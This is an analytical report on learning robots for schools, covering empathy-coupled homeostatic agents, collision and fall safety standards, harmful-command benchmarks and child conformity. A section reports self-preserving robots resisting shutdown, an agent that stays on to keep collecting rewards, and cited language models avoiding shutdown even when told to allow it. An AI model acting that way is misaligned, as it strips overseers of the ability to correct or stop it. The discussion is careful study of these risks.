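Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose robots that must maintain homeostasis, which means keeping internal states such as temperature and energy within the range needed to go on functioning. Animals have to do this to survive, but today's robots don't, because people keep them charged and repaired. Man and Damasio think feelings are how a mind registers the state of the body. They would build robots from soft materials containing sensors, Science News reports in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, so that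 a cut in the skin could endanger the parts beneath and the robot would have to notice and repair it. They also suggest two rules for such robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Their paper reports no experiment.

*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that research on artificial empathy has neglected feeling and so encourages sociopathic behaviour, like that of people who know how others feel and hurt them anyway. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California, Crable quotes Damasio as saying that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

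### From looking after itself to looking after others

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts with vulnerability. A robot with a scratched camera sees the stairs less clearly, so it is more likely to fall and damage itself further. The robot is also mortal, in the paper's sense, if it can end up in a state it cannot recover from, such as smashed at the bottom of the stairs. Designers can easily build both conditions into a simulation, for instance by making a robot's vision blur as its energy falls.

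Christov-Moore and colleagues say that these conditions make a drive for self-maintenance necessary, but this doesn't follow from vulnerability alone. A washing machine can break down, but it does nothing to prevent it. Animals have the drive because those without it left fewer descendants, and a robot would have to get it from its designers.

A machine with this drive will do best over a long period if it keeps its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this empowerment, which is roughly the range of future states a machine can bring about by its own actions. A robot with a full battery can reach any classroom, one with a nearly empty battery can reach only the charger, and a broken one can do nothing. Simulations give this idea some support. The paper cites simulated agents that tried only to maximise the variety of their future paths, and they explored freely when they had plenty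 of energy and went straight to food when they were running low.

The last step is concern for others. A caretaker who can replace a wheel keeps the robot moving, so the robot has a reason to keep the caretaker well and willing to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that a machine's self has no fixed boundary, so the machine may come to treat an agent that reliably coordinates with it as part of what it has to maintain. They argue for this step but do not test it.

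The argument applies to some people in a school better than others. A robot that looks after whoever is useful to it has no reason to comfort a five-year-old who can do nothing for it. The point about boundaries favours people who behave predictably, and an upset child often doesn't. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent can gain in the short run by restricting others, but argue that this tends to backfire in the long run when agents depend on one another. Their argument is most convincing when the agents need each other about equally, and a robot may not need its pupils at all.

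### A test of self-maintenance

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested whether a program learns better when it has something at stake. A small neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, the size of the adjustment it makes after each example, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. Once every 100 images or so, the network could accept or refuse the current digit's effect, and it chose by trying both learning rates on the images it had just seen. Meanwhile, the researchers kept swapping labels, so that pictures of zeros, for example, suddenly counted as nines.

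The network with something at stake did slightly worse than an ordinary one with a fixed learning rate when the labels never changed. But when the labels changed every 100 images, it kept improving, while the ordinary network did little better than guessing.

Having something at stake may not have caused the improvement. Unlike the ordinary network, this one could adjust its learning rate to suit the conditions, and Man and colleagues did not compare it with standard methods that also adjust learning during training. In their published pseudocode, the rate changes according to the digit the network predicts, so misreading a digit does not directly harm it. If the program they ran works the same way, the network was less vulnerable than they suggest. The experiment also involved only one network, so it could not test concern for anyone else.

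### The arithmetic of sharing food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the step to helping others. They used homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from the agent's own internal state. A number D, the drive, measures how far that state is from where it should be, and the reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

r = β (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁),

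where β is a constant that sets the scale. An agent that gets less hungry earns a positive reward, and one that gets hungrier earns a negative one.

Their simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent has food, and its partner can only wait. Each agent is either fed, with a drive of −ln 0.95 (about 0.05), or hungry, with a drive of −ln 0.05 (about 3.00). At each step, the agent with the food either eats it or gives it to its partner, and whichever agent gets the food becomes fed. A fed agent that doesn't get the food at that step has a 0.1 chance of becoming hungry, and a hungry one stays hungry until it gets some.

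To make one agent care about the other, Yoshida and Man used homeostatic coupling, which counts the partner's bad state as part of the agent's own:

D = D_self + w D_partner.

The weight w sets how much the partner matters. The table shows the expected drives one step later if the agent is fed and its partner is hungry.

| | If it eats | If it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Its own drive | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.345 |
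| Partner's drive | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Total with w = 0 | 0.05 | 0.345 |
| Total with w = 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

Without coupling, the agent should eat even though it isn't hungry, because giving carries a small risk of hunger. With a coupling weight w of 0.5, it should give. The total drive before it acts is 1.55, so with β at 1, the expected reward is 1.18 for giving and zero for eating.

Giving is better whenever 0.345 + 0.05w is less than 0.05 + 3.00w, which means whenever w is above 0.1. This threshold equals the agent's chance of becoming hungry if it gives, because the difference between fed and hungry is 2.95 for both agents. By giving, the agent takes a one-in-ten chance of losing 2.95 itself and is certain to save its partner 2.95, which counts w times as much.

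If the agent and its partner are both hungry and w is 0.5, eating the food leaves a total of 0.05 + 1.50 = 1.55, and giving it to the partner leaves 3.00 + 0.025 = 3.025. The agent feeds itself first because that leaves the lower total. It would feed its partner first only if w were above 1.

This calculation covers only one step. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents learned by trial and error over many steps, with later rewards counting slightly less, and a hungry agent could eat at one step and give at the next.

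### Four kinds of agent in three simulated worlds

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent and trained each one 20 times. In the versions with coupling, they set w to 0.5. An episode ended early if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row, so a long episode meant both were doing well.

| Version | Sees partner's state | Coupled to it | Result in the food-sharing test |
|---|---|---|---|
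| None | No | No | Rarely gave food, and episodes stayed short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes | Gave food often, and both stayed fed |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Gave food mainly when the partner was hungry, and both stayed fed |

The affective version could not see whether its partner needed anything, so it had to give blindly. Cognitive empathy was therefore useful only to an agent that already had a reason to help.

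The second world was a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner stuck at the other. The agent had to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over, so helping took several steps that brought no immediate relief. In the third, both agents moved freely about a field. An agent became stranded if its energy ran very low or if it had an accident, which had a 0.0005 chance of happening at each step. Coupled agents learned to collect food and bring it to a stranded partner. In both worlds, agents without coupling did not learn to help in this way, even if they could see the partner's state.

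Observation alone predictably failed in the first world. When w is 0, eating is always the better choice, whatever the partner's state, so information about the partner can't change the decision. Yoshida and Man make the same point in their analysis.

The third world is a more interesting test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that long-term self-interest leads to care, because each agent might need the other to rescue it. The agents did not help each other, which is some evidence against the argument, but their incentive to help was weak. A reward 100 steps away counted only about 37% as much as an immediate one, and an agent had only about a 5% chance of an accident in that time. Agents that planned further ahead or had more accidents might behave differently.

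### A second agent, and how to stop it helping

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026), an independent research engineer, repeated the comparison with a very different agent. This agent doesn't learn. It follows rules Sanyal wrote by hand and plans by predicting its own future internal state. Its score includes no reward for the partner's welfare, and the partner can affect its decisions only through coupling, which adds the partner's distress, multiplied by a weight λ, to the agent's own.

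In a one-step test, the agent began with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent ate its food when λ was below about 0.91 and gave it to its partner when λ was higher. Giving the food away left the agent with 0.54 instead of 0.79, and its partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

In a longer test, food was at one end of a corridor, the partner at the other, and a hazard in between. The coupled agent fetched the food and delivered it on the ninth of 18 steps. An agent that could see the partner's state but had no coupling behaved exactly like one that could not see it.

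Sanyal then disabled parts of the agent to see how its behavior changed. The helping stopped in both tests when Sanyal switched off the coupling or fed it a false signal of the partner's energy. A sham change that left the coupling intact made no difference. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the helping depended on the coupling and on accurate information about the partner.

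The coupled agent helped at every λ tested from 0.25 to 1 when it used little energy, but at none of them when living and moving used more. A school robot built this way might therefore help pupils in the morning and ignore them on a busy afternoon, when its battery was low. The thresholds also differed widely between tests (0.1 in the calculation above, 0.91 in Sanyal's one-step test and 0.25 or less in the corridor), which suggests that no single weight will suit every task.

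Sanyal repeated each test with 64 random seeds, but the simulation has no randomness, so every repeat gave the same result. As Sanyal acknowledges, the study also can't show that observation never leads to helping, because without coupling this agent has no way to use what it sees.

### The coupling did not come from the body

All of Yoshida and Man's agents had bodies that could run down, including the ones that let their partners starve. The helpful agents differed only in having a coupling weight, w, that the researchers had set above zero. The results therefore support the claim that coupling produces help, but they are not evidence that vulnerable agents develop coupling.

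An agent's own needs made it less willing to help. If D_self is left out of the equation for total drive, the agent loses nothing by giving and should feed a hungry partner at any w above zero. A robot with no needs and a strong concern for pupils might therefore be more helpful than one that also has to keep its battery charged. Neither study tested an agent with concern for others but no needs of its own, though this would be the obvious comparison for finding out whether vulnerability matters.

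Christov-Moore and colleagues describe Yoshida and Man's finding as the most direct support for their own account of care. It fits their idea that an agent helps when its self includes others, but Yoshida and Man had extended the agent's self by hand. Another simulation that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite has a similar limitation. Its agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement so that a pet could move more, without any explicit goal of helping. But this happened when the pet's states were part of the agent's representation of the world, so increasing the pet's options also increased the variety the agent was trying to maximise.

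A supporter could reply that evolution also had to build coupling into animals, and that nobody thinks less of a parent's love for that reason. This is fair, but it makes the proposal much more like Byrnes's. In both, designers have to build in concern for others, because a robot won't acquire it from having a fragile body or learning in a friendly school.

### Reading a child's state

In most of these simulations, the agent received exact information about its partner's condition. A robot would have to infer a child's condition from the child's face, voice and behaviour. Yoshida and Man tested a simplified version of this problem, in which each agent displayed an expression made up of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food learned to estimate its own energy from its own expressions, then applied the same method to its partner's expressions.

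In the five-position world, both partners lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average when the agents had coupling and a trained decoder. With cognitive empathy alone, they lasted about 350. A partner that started at its ideal energy level and was never fed would last about 333 steps, so cognitive empathy alone barely helped. Coupled agents with an untrained decoder, which turned expressions into energy estimates more or less arbitrarily, still lasted about 1,100 to 1,600 steps. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result and cannot fully explain it.

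This is the only case where having its own needs clearly helped an agent understand another. But it worked because both agents' expressions depended on their energy in exactly the same way, as is roughly true within a species. A robot and a child would express their needs differently. For example, a robot might flash a red light when its battery is low, while a hungry child might go quiet or snap at a friend. A robot that had learned only from its own signals would not know what the child's silence meant.

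People could teach it instead. Lim and Yalçin describe a simple robot that linked its physical states to the voices of human caregivers as they praised it, scolded it, comforted it or sought its attention. They add that fuller emotional development would take much more learning from the ground up. Using a language model would be quicker, since it already contains much information about what children do when they are hungry or upset. Designers could then connect the robot to the model's estimate of how a pupil felt, but in that case the robot would not need feelings of its own to understand the pupil's.

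Mistakes in the robot's estimate of a pupil's drive would also affect its concern for that pupil. Suppose a quiet pupil has a drive of 3.00 and the robot estimates it at 0.05. With w at 0.5, the pupil adds 0.025 to the robot's total instead of 1.50, and the robot carries on with its errand. The robot might also learn to lower its estimate without helping anyone, by looking away from unhappy pupils or getting them to smile. Yoshida and Man's agents could not do this, because their partners were always in view and could not fake an expression.

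### When the robot has a reason to stay on

A robot that tries to preserve itself may also resist shutdown. The usual worry is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running, so even a robot that doesn't value its own survival may try to avoid being turned off. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where staying on becomes an end in itself. An agent that is meant to shut itself down earns small rewards for steps towards doing so, and stays on to keep collecting them. In a homeostatic robot, by contrast, designers make self-preservation a goal on purpose.

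How strongly such a robot would resist shutdown depends on how much reward it would lose. Suppose that shutdown freezes the drive in Yoshida and Man's first world and ends all further rewards. A fed agent without coupling would lose nothing, because the best it can do is keep eating and stay at 0.05, which earns no reward. A hungry one would lose the 2.95 it could earn by eating. A fed agent with w at 0.5 and a hungry partner would lose the expected 1.18 it could earn by giving. Coupling can therefore create a new reason to resist, and a robot comforting a pupil might try to stop a teacher from turning it off.

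Christov-Moore and colleagues' version would probably resist being turned off more. They count a state as terminal if an agent in it can no longer act or recover by itself, even if someone else could restore it. A robot that a caretaker turns off every evening enters such a state each time, so its designers would have to teach it to treat being turned off as sleep rather than death.

Some philosophers think the general danger of machines resisting shutdown is overstated. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the evidence of resistance is limited and that a machine may care more about other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, than about staying on. In the largest study Thorstad discusses, thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown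 in 88 to 95% of trials. When they were instructed to allow shutdown, two of them avoided it in only 0% and 2% of trials, but the third still did so in 72%. Another team found that three leading models complied fully once they knew exactly how to shut themselves down.

These models were trying to finish a task, and nobody had deliberately given them a need to survive, so their compliance is weak evidence of how a robot with that need would behave. Thorstad's point about competing goals still applies. A homeostatic robot would allow shutdown if it gave enough weight to its users' wishes, but its designers would have to make sure it did.

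Man and colleagues, who support the theory, end their paper by asking what could go wrong with robots designed for self-preservation. They repeat Man and Damasio's proposal to give the robots empathy as well. The simulations partly support this, since coupled agents gave up food at some risk to themselves. But with w at 0.5, the agents would still feed themselves first when both were hungry, whereas a school would want a robot that always put a child's safety ahead of its own.

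Christov-Moore and colleagues admit that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They answer that a machine powerful enough to reshape the world but with no stake in it may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable machine may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. They also expect a vulnerable machine to be cautious about anything irreversible. That caution would be useful when a robot carries a child's science project downstairs, but it could also give the robot a reason to resist shutdown if it regards shutdown as irreversible.

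### Whether such a machine could suffer

Lim and Yalçin object to this approach on moral grounds. A robot that could truly share someone's pain would have to be able to feel pain, and building one might amount to inflicting pain on it. They ask whether this is necessary and whether the benefits could justify it. They also worry that a robot driven to reduce its own pain might try to get rid of the cause, which could include the people who came to it for sympathy.

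It is unclear when, if ever, the objection would begin to apply. Lim and Yalçin compare a low battery to hunger and hot motors to being too hot, but point out that a robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger and few people think it has feelings. Yoshida and Man's agents have less of a body than a vacuum cleaner, and a drive of 3.00 is only a number in a program. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about consciousness or moral status. But Man and Damasio want machines with equivalents of feeling, and the objection becomes more serious the more fully they succeed.

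If a robot could feel, coupling its drive to other people's would add to its suffering. Suppose a robot in a class of thirty adds every pupil's drive to its own, weighted by w = 0.5, and ten pupils are unhappy at 3.00 each. Those ten add 15 to its total, five times as much as its own hunger would. If that total measured real distress, the robot would be miserable for much of the school day, and its designers would have deliberately built it that way.

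The simulations suggest a way to avoid this. Their agents helped because of a term in an equation, and nobody claims that they felt anything. If the same is possible in a real robot, engineers could make it considerate without making it capable of suffering. A school that only wanted a considerate robot would then have no reason to use one that feels, though Man and Damasio would still have a reason to build feeling machines, because they hope to use them to study consciousness.

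## Physical injury: contact, falls and harmful instructions

Even a robot with strong concern for others can hit someone its cameras missed. It can also fall on people, or carry out a harmful act that its model generated or a person requested. Learning makes each of these dangers harder to control, because engineers usually show that a machine is safe by testing it and then leaving it unchanged.

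### How fast an arm may move near people

In 2016 ISO, the international standards body, published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) has since moved most of it into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. One of the permitted ways of working lets the robot touch people, but not too hard.

The calculation treats the robot and the part of the body it hits as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents skin and flesh. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the limits step by step. A robot of mass m₁ approaches a body part of mass m₂ at speed v. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m₁v / (m₁ + m₂). The force peaks at that moment, and the spring then holds the kinetic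 energy that the two masses have lost between them:

E = ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂).

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

F = v√(kμ),

so the robot's top speed is the force limit divided by √(kμ).

Each mass is an effective mass, meaning the part of the body's mass that takes part in the collision. For an arm, ISO/TS 15066 uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load counts as 10 kg. Suppose it hits an adult's chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kg, so that μ is 8 kg. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's social accident insurance body, DGUV, gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and limits the force to 140 newtons if the person is trapped, or 280 newtons if the contact is brief. The highest speed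 within the brief-contact limit is then 280 / √(25,000 × 8), or about 0.63 metres per second, roughly half walking pace. At that speed, the collision puts about 1.6 joules into the chest, the energy a 100-gram apple gains by falling 1.6 metres.

The same arm has to move much more slowly in less favourable cases.

| What the arm hits | Force limit | Stiffness | μ | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
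| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, trapped against a wall | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 10 kg | 0.28 m/s |
| Face, free to move back | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 2.9 kg | 0.14 m/s |

The second row assumes that the trapped person is immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend. It also applies the limit for a lasting squeeze to the first impact, which is stricter than DGUV requires. The third row assumes a 4 kg head. DGUV doesn't allow a higher force on the face or skull for brief contact than for lasting contact, and wants engineers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot reach anyone's head.

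The top speed also depends on what the robot is holding, because a sharp object concentrates the force. DGUV's pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre, or 240 for brief contact. If the corner of a ruler the robot is carrying briefly touches the breastbone over 0.2 square centimetres, the force must not exceed 48 newtons, which limits the top speed to about 0.11 metres per second. For this reason, ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Engineers can validate only a whole application, including the objects the robot handles and the program it runs.

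The formula uses the speed at which the person and the robot approach each other. A pupil who runs into a stationary arm at 2 metres per second therefore reaches about three times the first limit, and the robot's policy could not have slowed the pupil down.

### Limits set for working adults

Some of the limits have a weak basis, although they look precise. DGUV took the pressure limits from a study in which 100 people reported when pressure on various parts of the body began to hurt. It set each limit at the third quartile of their pain thresholds, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below that pressure. The limits are therefore meant to prevent injury and serious pain, but not all discomfort.

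DGUV says the force limits, which determine the speeds in the table, came from a review of 180 publications. Zanella and colleagues trace both kinds of limit to the 100 volunteers. DGUV's account is probably more reliable, because DGUV commissioned the study and Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, also says the existing limits are based on a literature survey. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of the existing limits preliminary. Fraunhofer IFF has since calculated new limits for 29 parts of the body from experiments in which a pendulum struck more than 100 people or a device squeezed them.

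The volunteers in the original study were healthy adults, and the standards assume adults too. ISO 10218-2 covers workplaces where the public has little or no access and the people near the robot are "working adults". ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, does not apply where "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access". A robot arm that meets both standards in a factory has therefore not met any standard for use in a primary school.

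DGUV suggests keeping a robot arm's large movements away from an adult's head by lowering them, for instance below table level. In a classroom, that could bring the arm level with a five-year-old's face, where its speed limit would be less than a quarter of the limit at an adult's chest.

A child is also lighter, which surprisingly raises the top speed the formula allows. If a child's chest has an effective mass of 15 kg, and the force limit and stiffness stay the same, μ falls to 6 kg and the top speed rises from 0.63 to 0.72 metres per second. A lighter body moves away more easily, which reduces the force on the chest. But the child may then fall and hit a desk, and the formula doesn't cover anything after the moment of greatest force. The adult stiffness and force limit may also be wrong for a child. A school should therefore not assume that a speed is safe because the formula allows it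 for a child's weight.

ISO has a separate standard, ISO 13482, for robots used outside industry. It is also working on ISO 25874, a set of requirements common to industrial robots and to service robots, which people of any age or ability may use. ISO 25874 was still a working draft in January 2026.

### When the robot falls

A 60 kg humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has about 530 joules of potential energy (60 × 9.81 × 0.9), compared with about 2 joules of energy in the arm in the first example at its top speed. If the robot fell on someone, the floor would absorb much of this energy. But if it topples like a rigid pole 1.8 metres tall, the top of its head reaches the floor at about 7 metres per second.

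A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so cutting the power can make it fall on the person who pressed the stop button. Most other machines are safer with the power off, including industrial arms, which have brakes that hold them in place.

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, who built the robot Cog, explains that current humanoids regain their balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into their stiff bodies. If this fails, the energy is still in their metal legs, which can swing freely and hit anyone nearby. He also warns against assuming that larger humanoids are as safe as small ones. Doubling a robot's size in every direction multiplies its mass by eight, and he calculates that it needs eight times as much energy. The energy of a simple fall increases 16-fold, because the centre of mass is also twice as high.

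Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot. In a comment under the essay, he says that a few years ago he was much too close to a Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when it fell, and that he has not gone near a walking one since. This single near miss with an older machine is weak evidence of how often humanoids fall or injure people. Someone who appears to represent Agility replied that the company is working on a robot that can safely leave its enclosure, and called a 24-month timetable for doing so conservative. Brooks was unconvinced. A 3-metre gap would defeat the purpose of a robot that is supposed to learn from daily contact, because the robot could not shake a hand, pass a cup or find out how close people like it to stand.

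IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, found that most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stay upright without having to balance. ISO is drafting a standard for industrial robots that do have to balance, ISO 25785-1, and had a committee draft by June 2026. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around the middle of 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version as *prEN ISO 25785-1*. But the draft excludes robots in non-industrial settings, so it will not cover a humanoid in a classroom.

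Better control should make falls less frequent, but not less violent. SiliconANGLE reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, controls a humanoid's whole body and can adjust its centre of gravity to make falling less likely. A school could avoid most of the problem by choosing a robot with a low, heavy, wheeled base, which stays upright when the power fails. Brooks expects many so-called humanoids to get wheels anyway. Stairs would still be dangerous. In Butter-Bench, the model controlling a wheeled office robot drove it over an edge.

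### When the robot agrees to do harm

Speed limits and a stable base don't help if a robot slowly and carefully does something harmful. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would approve such acts. They based the harmful tasks on research and on FBI reports about abuse involving technology, such as stalking someone with a tracking tag or a hidden camera. Some instructions stated the harm openly and others implied it, according to IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*. The researchers also tested how the models behaved when given personal information about someone, such as gender, nationality or religion.

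Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that all the models tended to discriminate and fell short on important safety tests, and that each of them accepted one or more seriously harmful commands. Approving no harmful commands is a demanding standard, since a model that wrongly approves 2% of them has an 87% chance of approving at least one out of a hundred. A school might well want that standard, since pupils could try a hundred commands in a week, but the result doesn't show how often the models failed. The researchers first released the paper in June 2024, so some of the models are probably long out of date.

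Hundt stresses that a robot's actions and their consequences can be many steps apart. A pupil might tell a robot to fetch the blue bag by the window, and later to put it on top of the cupboard. Neither request sounds harmful, but the bag may hold another pupil's asthma inhaler. A model that judges each instruction separately would approve both. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that tests score the final state of the world against what the user intended rather than the literal instruction. Here the pupil intended the harm, so a good test would also have to consider what the other pupil needed.

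A robot may also cause harm by misjudging an ordinary task. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

| Part | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Injury | Read a scenario based on US injury records, then judge the likely injury, its severity and how an action would change the risk |
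| Constraints | Follow the safety limits of a particular robot body, such as how much force it may use or how far it can reach |
| Video | Watch a danger develop and judge when to step in |

Models did better with text than with video, and *ARC* (2026) reports that none of them reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. Additional training helped a great deal. In *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026), researchers trained models on worked examples of reasoning about safety, which gave the best results on the constraints and halved the length of the models' reasoning. The failures were therefore partly due to insufficient training, which developers can fix, and newer models may already do much better.

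Shorter reasoning matters because a robot has to react in time. An arm moving at 0.63 metres per second travels about 1.3 metres during two seconds of model reasoning. Smaller models that fit on the robot respond faster, but they scored lower than large ones that run in a data centre. A robot therefore needs a simpler, faster system to stop the arm, and can use the model for the slower decision of whether to start the task.

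Google DeepMind (2026) released the latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July. It tests a model that directs a robot by calling on a separate model for the movements. The directing model has to decide whether a task is within the robot's reach and strength, what to do when it is unsure, and whether to stop or continue. Google says in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the directing model in this release made "significant gains" in following safety instructions and on a test of human proximity, though these are the developer's claims about its own product.

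Such a score also cannot replace checking the robot in its workplace. *ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests the model and does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* says that none of the benchmarks it considers measures a real robot's full response time, from the first sign of danger to the end of the movement.

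Attackers are also a danger. *From bits to atoms* (2026) describes how malicious instructions can pass from a robot's planning software to its motors.

### Certifying a policy that keeps changing

A factory normally measures the forces in a few likely collisions, corrects anything over the limit and then runs the same program for months. DGUV recommends yearly inspections and new measurements after the program changes. If a learning robot's policy counts as its program, which seems the natural reading, a robot that updates its policy every night would need new measurements every day. Engineers would also struggle to choose which collisions to measure, because a robot with a learned policy doesn't follow a fixed path.

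DGUV's rules suggest a way round this. When engineers measure a collision, they must switch off any limit on speed or force that isn't a certified safety function, or assume the worst case. A policy's learned habit of slowing down near people therefore doesn't count, but a separate, certified controller that caps the arm at 0.28 metres per second does. If the measurements are acceptable at that speed, the policy can change without taking the arm above the speed tested.

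DGUV requires the controller's safety functions to reach performance level d, which under ISO 13849-1 means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The ASIMOV-2.0 paper lists ISO 13849-1 among the standards that AI systems could meet only after closing the gaps found in its tests.

European law is also changing. The European edition of ISO 10218-2, which Slovakia's standards office published as ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), gives manufacturers a voluntary way to comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive. A Machinery Regulation that the EU adopted in 2023 is due to replace that directive in January 2027. As adopted, it requires outside assessment of machines in which a self-evolving, machine-learned system performs a safety function. A robot that learns its tasks but leaves its speed limit to an ordinary controller would probably fall outside that category.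 Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep learned systems separate from safety functions, but a learned policy could then select harmful actions without having undergone this assessment.

Only a long record of safe use can rule out some dangers, and continual learning prevents a robot from building that record. Suppose a school authority wants 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours. If injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, it needs about 300,000 hours of use without a serious injury, because the chance of seeing none in that time at a rate of one per 100,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5%. A hundred robots that each work 1,200 hours a year would take two and a half years to reach that total. If their policy changes every night, no version runs for more than about 600 hours across all the robots. The authority could count hours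 from earlier versions only if it had reason to think the updates had not made the robots more dangerous.

Learning by trial and error also requires the robot to do things whose results it cannot predict. If a robot takes 2,000 actions a day and 1% of them are experiments, it runs 20 experiments daily. Most will be harmless, and designers can restrict them, as Song and colleagues did when they gave Sota only six ways of speaking. But a robot can learn from experience how close people let it come only by sometimes coming too close. People can also teach it dangerous habits, by accident or on purpose.

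### Where the safeguards stop

A separate speed and force limit is the best protection against hard contact, but it does not protect against falls. A limit set for an empty gripper may also be too high once the robot has learned to hand out rulers. Nor would the limit prevent harmful actions done slowly, such as pouring bleach into a cup.

Many developers therefore combine several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines a model that reasons about safety with low-level systems such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's newer models are also designed to stop when someone enters the robot's working area. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so under DGUV's rules it could not count towards the measured limits. A robot with this feature would also seldom move in a school, because someone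 is nearly always within reach.

*LEASH* (2026) proposes guarding against harmful choices with three checks around whatever model controls the robot. Developers can replace the model without rebuilding the checks. This suits a learning robot well, because the checks need not change when its control policy does. However, the planner and all three checks share one safety policy. If that policy omits a danger, such as hiding a pupil's inhaler, every stage may miss it.

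Robots trained in simulation make many of their mistakes where nobody can get hurt. A simulated humanoid can fall thousands of times while it learns to balance. But a simulation covers only what its designers thought to include, and as Senft and colleagues pointed out, none reproduces children well enough. A robot that balances well in simulation may still fall when two pupils hang from its arm.

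Re-testing after each update can catch a decline in a policy's performance on the test, but it will miss changes that the test doesn't cover. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* points out that current tests of whether a robot acts prudently omit sudden faults and disturbances. Testing also takes time, so developers have a reason to do less of it when updates are frequent.

A school could reduce this pressure by separating learning from use. During term, the robot would record its experience without changing its policy. In the holidays, the developers would retrain it, repeat the collision measurements and the tests of harmful instructions, and try the new version with adults first. Each version would then run for a whole term, long enough for staff to learn how it behaves. The robot would learn more slowly under this arrangement. If it did something in September that annoyed a teacher, it would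 keep doing it until Christmas unless she could correct it with an instruction.

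## Effects on pupils and staff: influence, attachment and privacy

A robot can change how the people around it think and behave even if it never injures anyone. This affects what the robot learns as well as what they learn, because a child who defers to a robot or feels sorry for it will correct it differently from a child who sees it as a machine. A robot that learns from people also has to record them, and in Salamanca, New York, a dispute over pupils' data helped to stop a classroom robot before it went into use.

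### Children who go along with robots

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one member of each group were secretly working for him, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The remaining person went along with them 32% of the time, although the right answer was obvious.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the test with three NAO robots, the model used in the Plymouth tutoring study. They named the robots Snap, Crackle and Pop, gave them different voices, and had them occasionally glance at the participant after answering. Of 60 adults, 20 took the test alone, 20 with three people who gave wrong answers, and 20 with the robots. Of 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 took it alone and 22 with the robots.

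Adults made more mistakes alongside people but not alongside robots, while children did make more mistakes alongside robots. The published test statistics imply that the children gave 65 wrong answers in the 264 rounds where the robots were wrong, or about 25%, compared with about 13% for children on their own. The robots therefore changed roughly one answer in eight. Of the 65 wrong answers, 48 matched the robots', whereas random mistakes would have matched half the time. The children did no worse in the rounds where the robots were right, so the robots were not simply distracting them.

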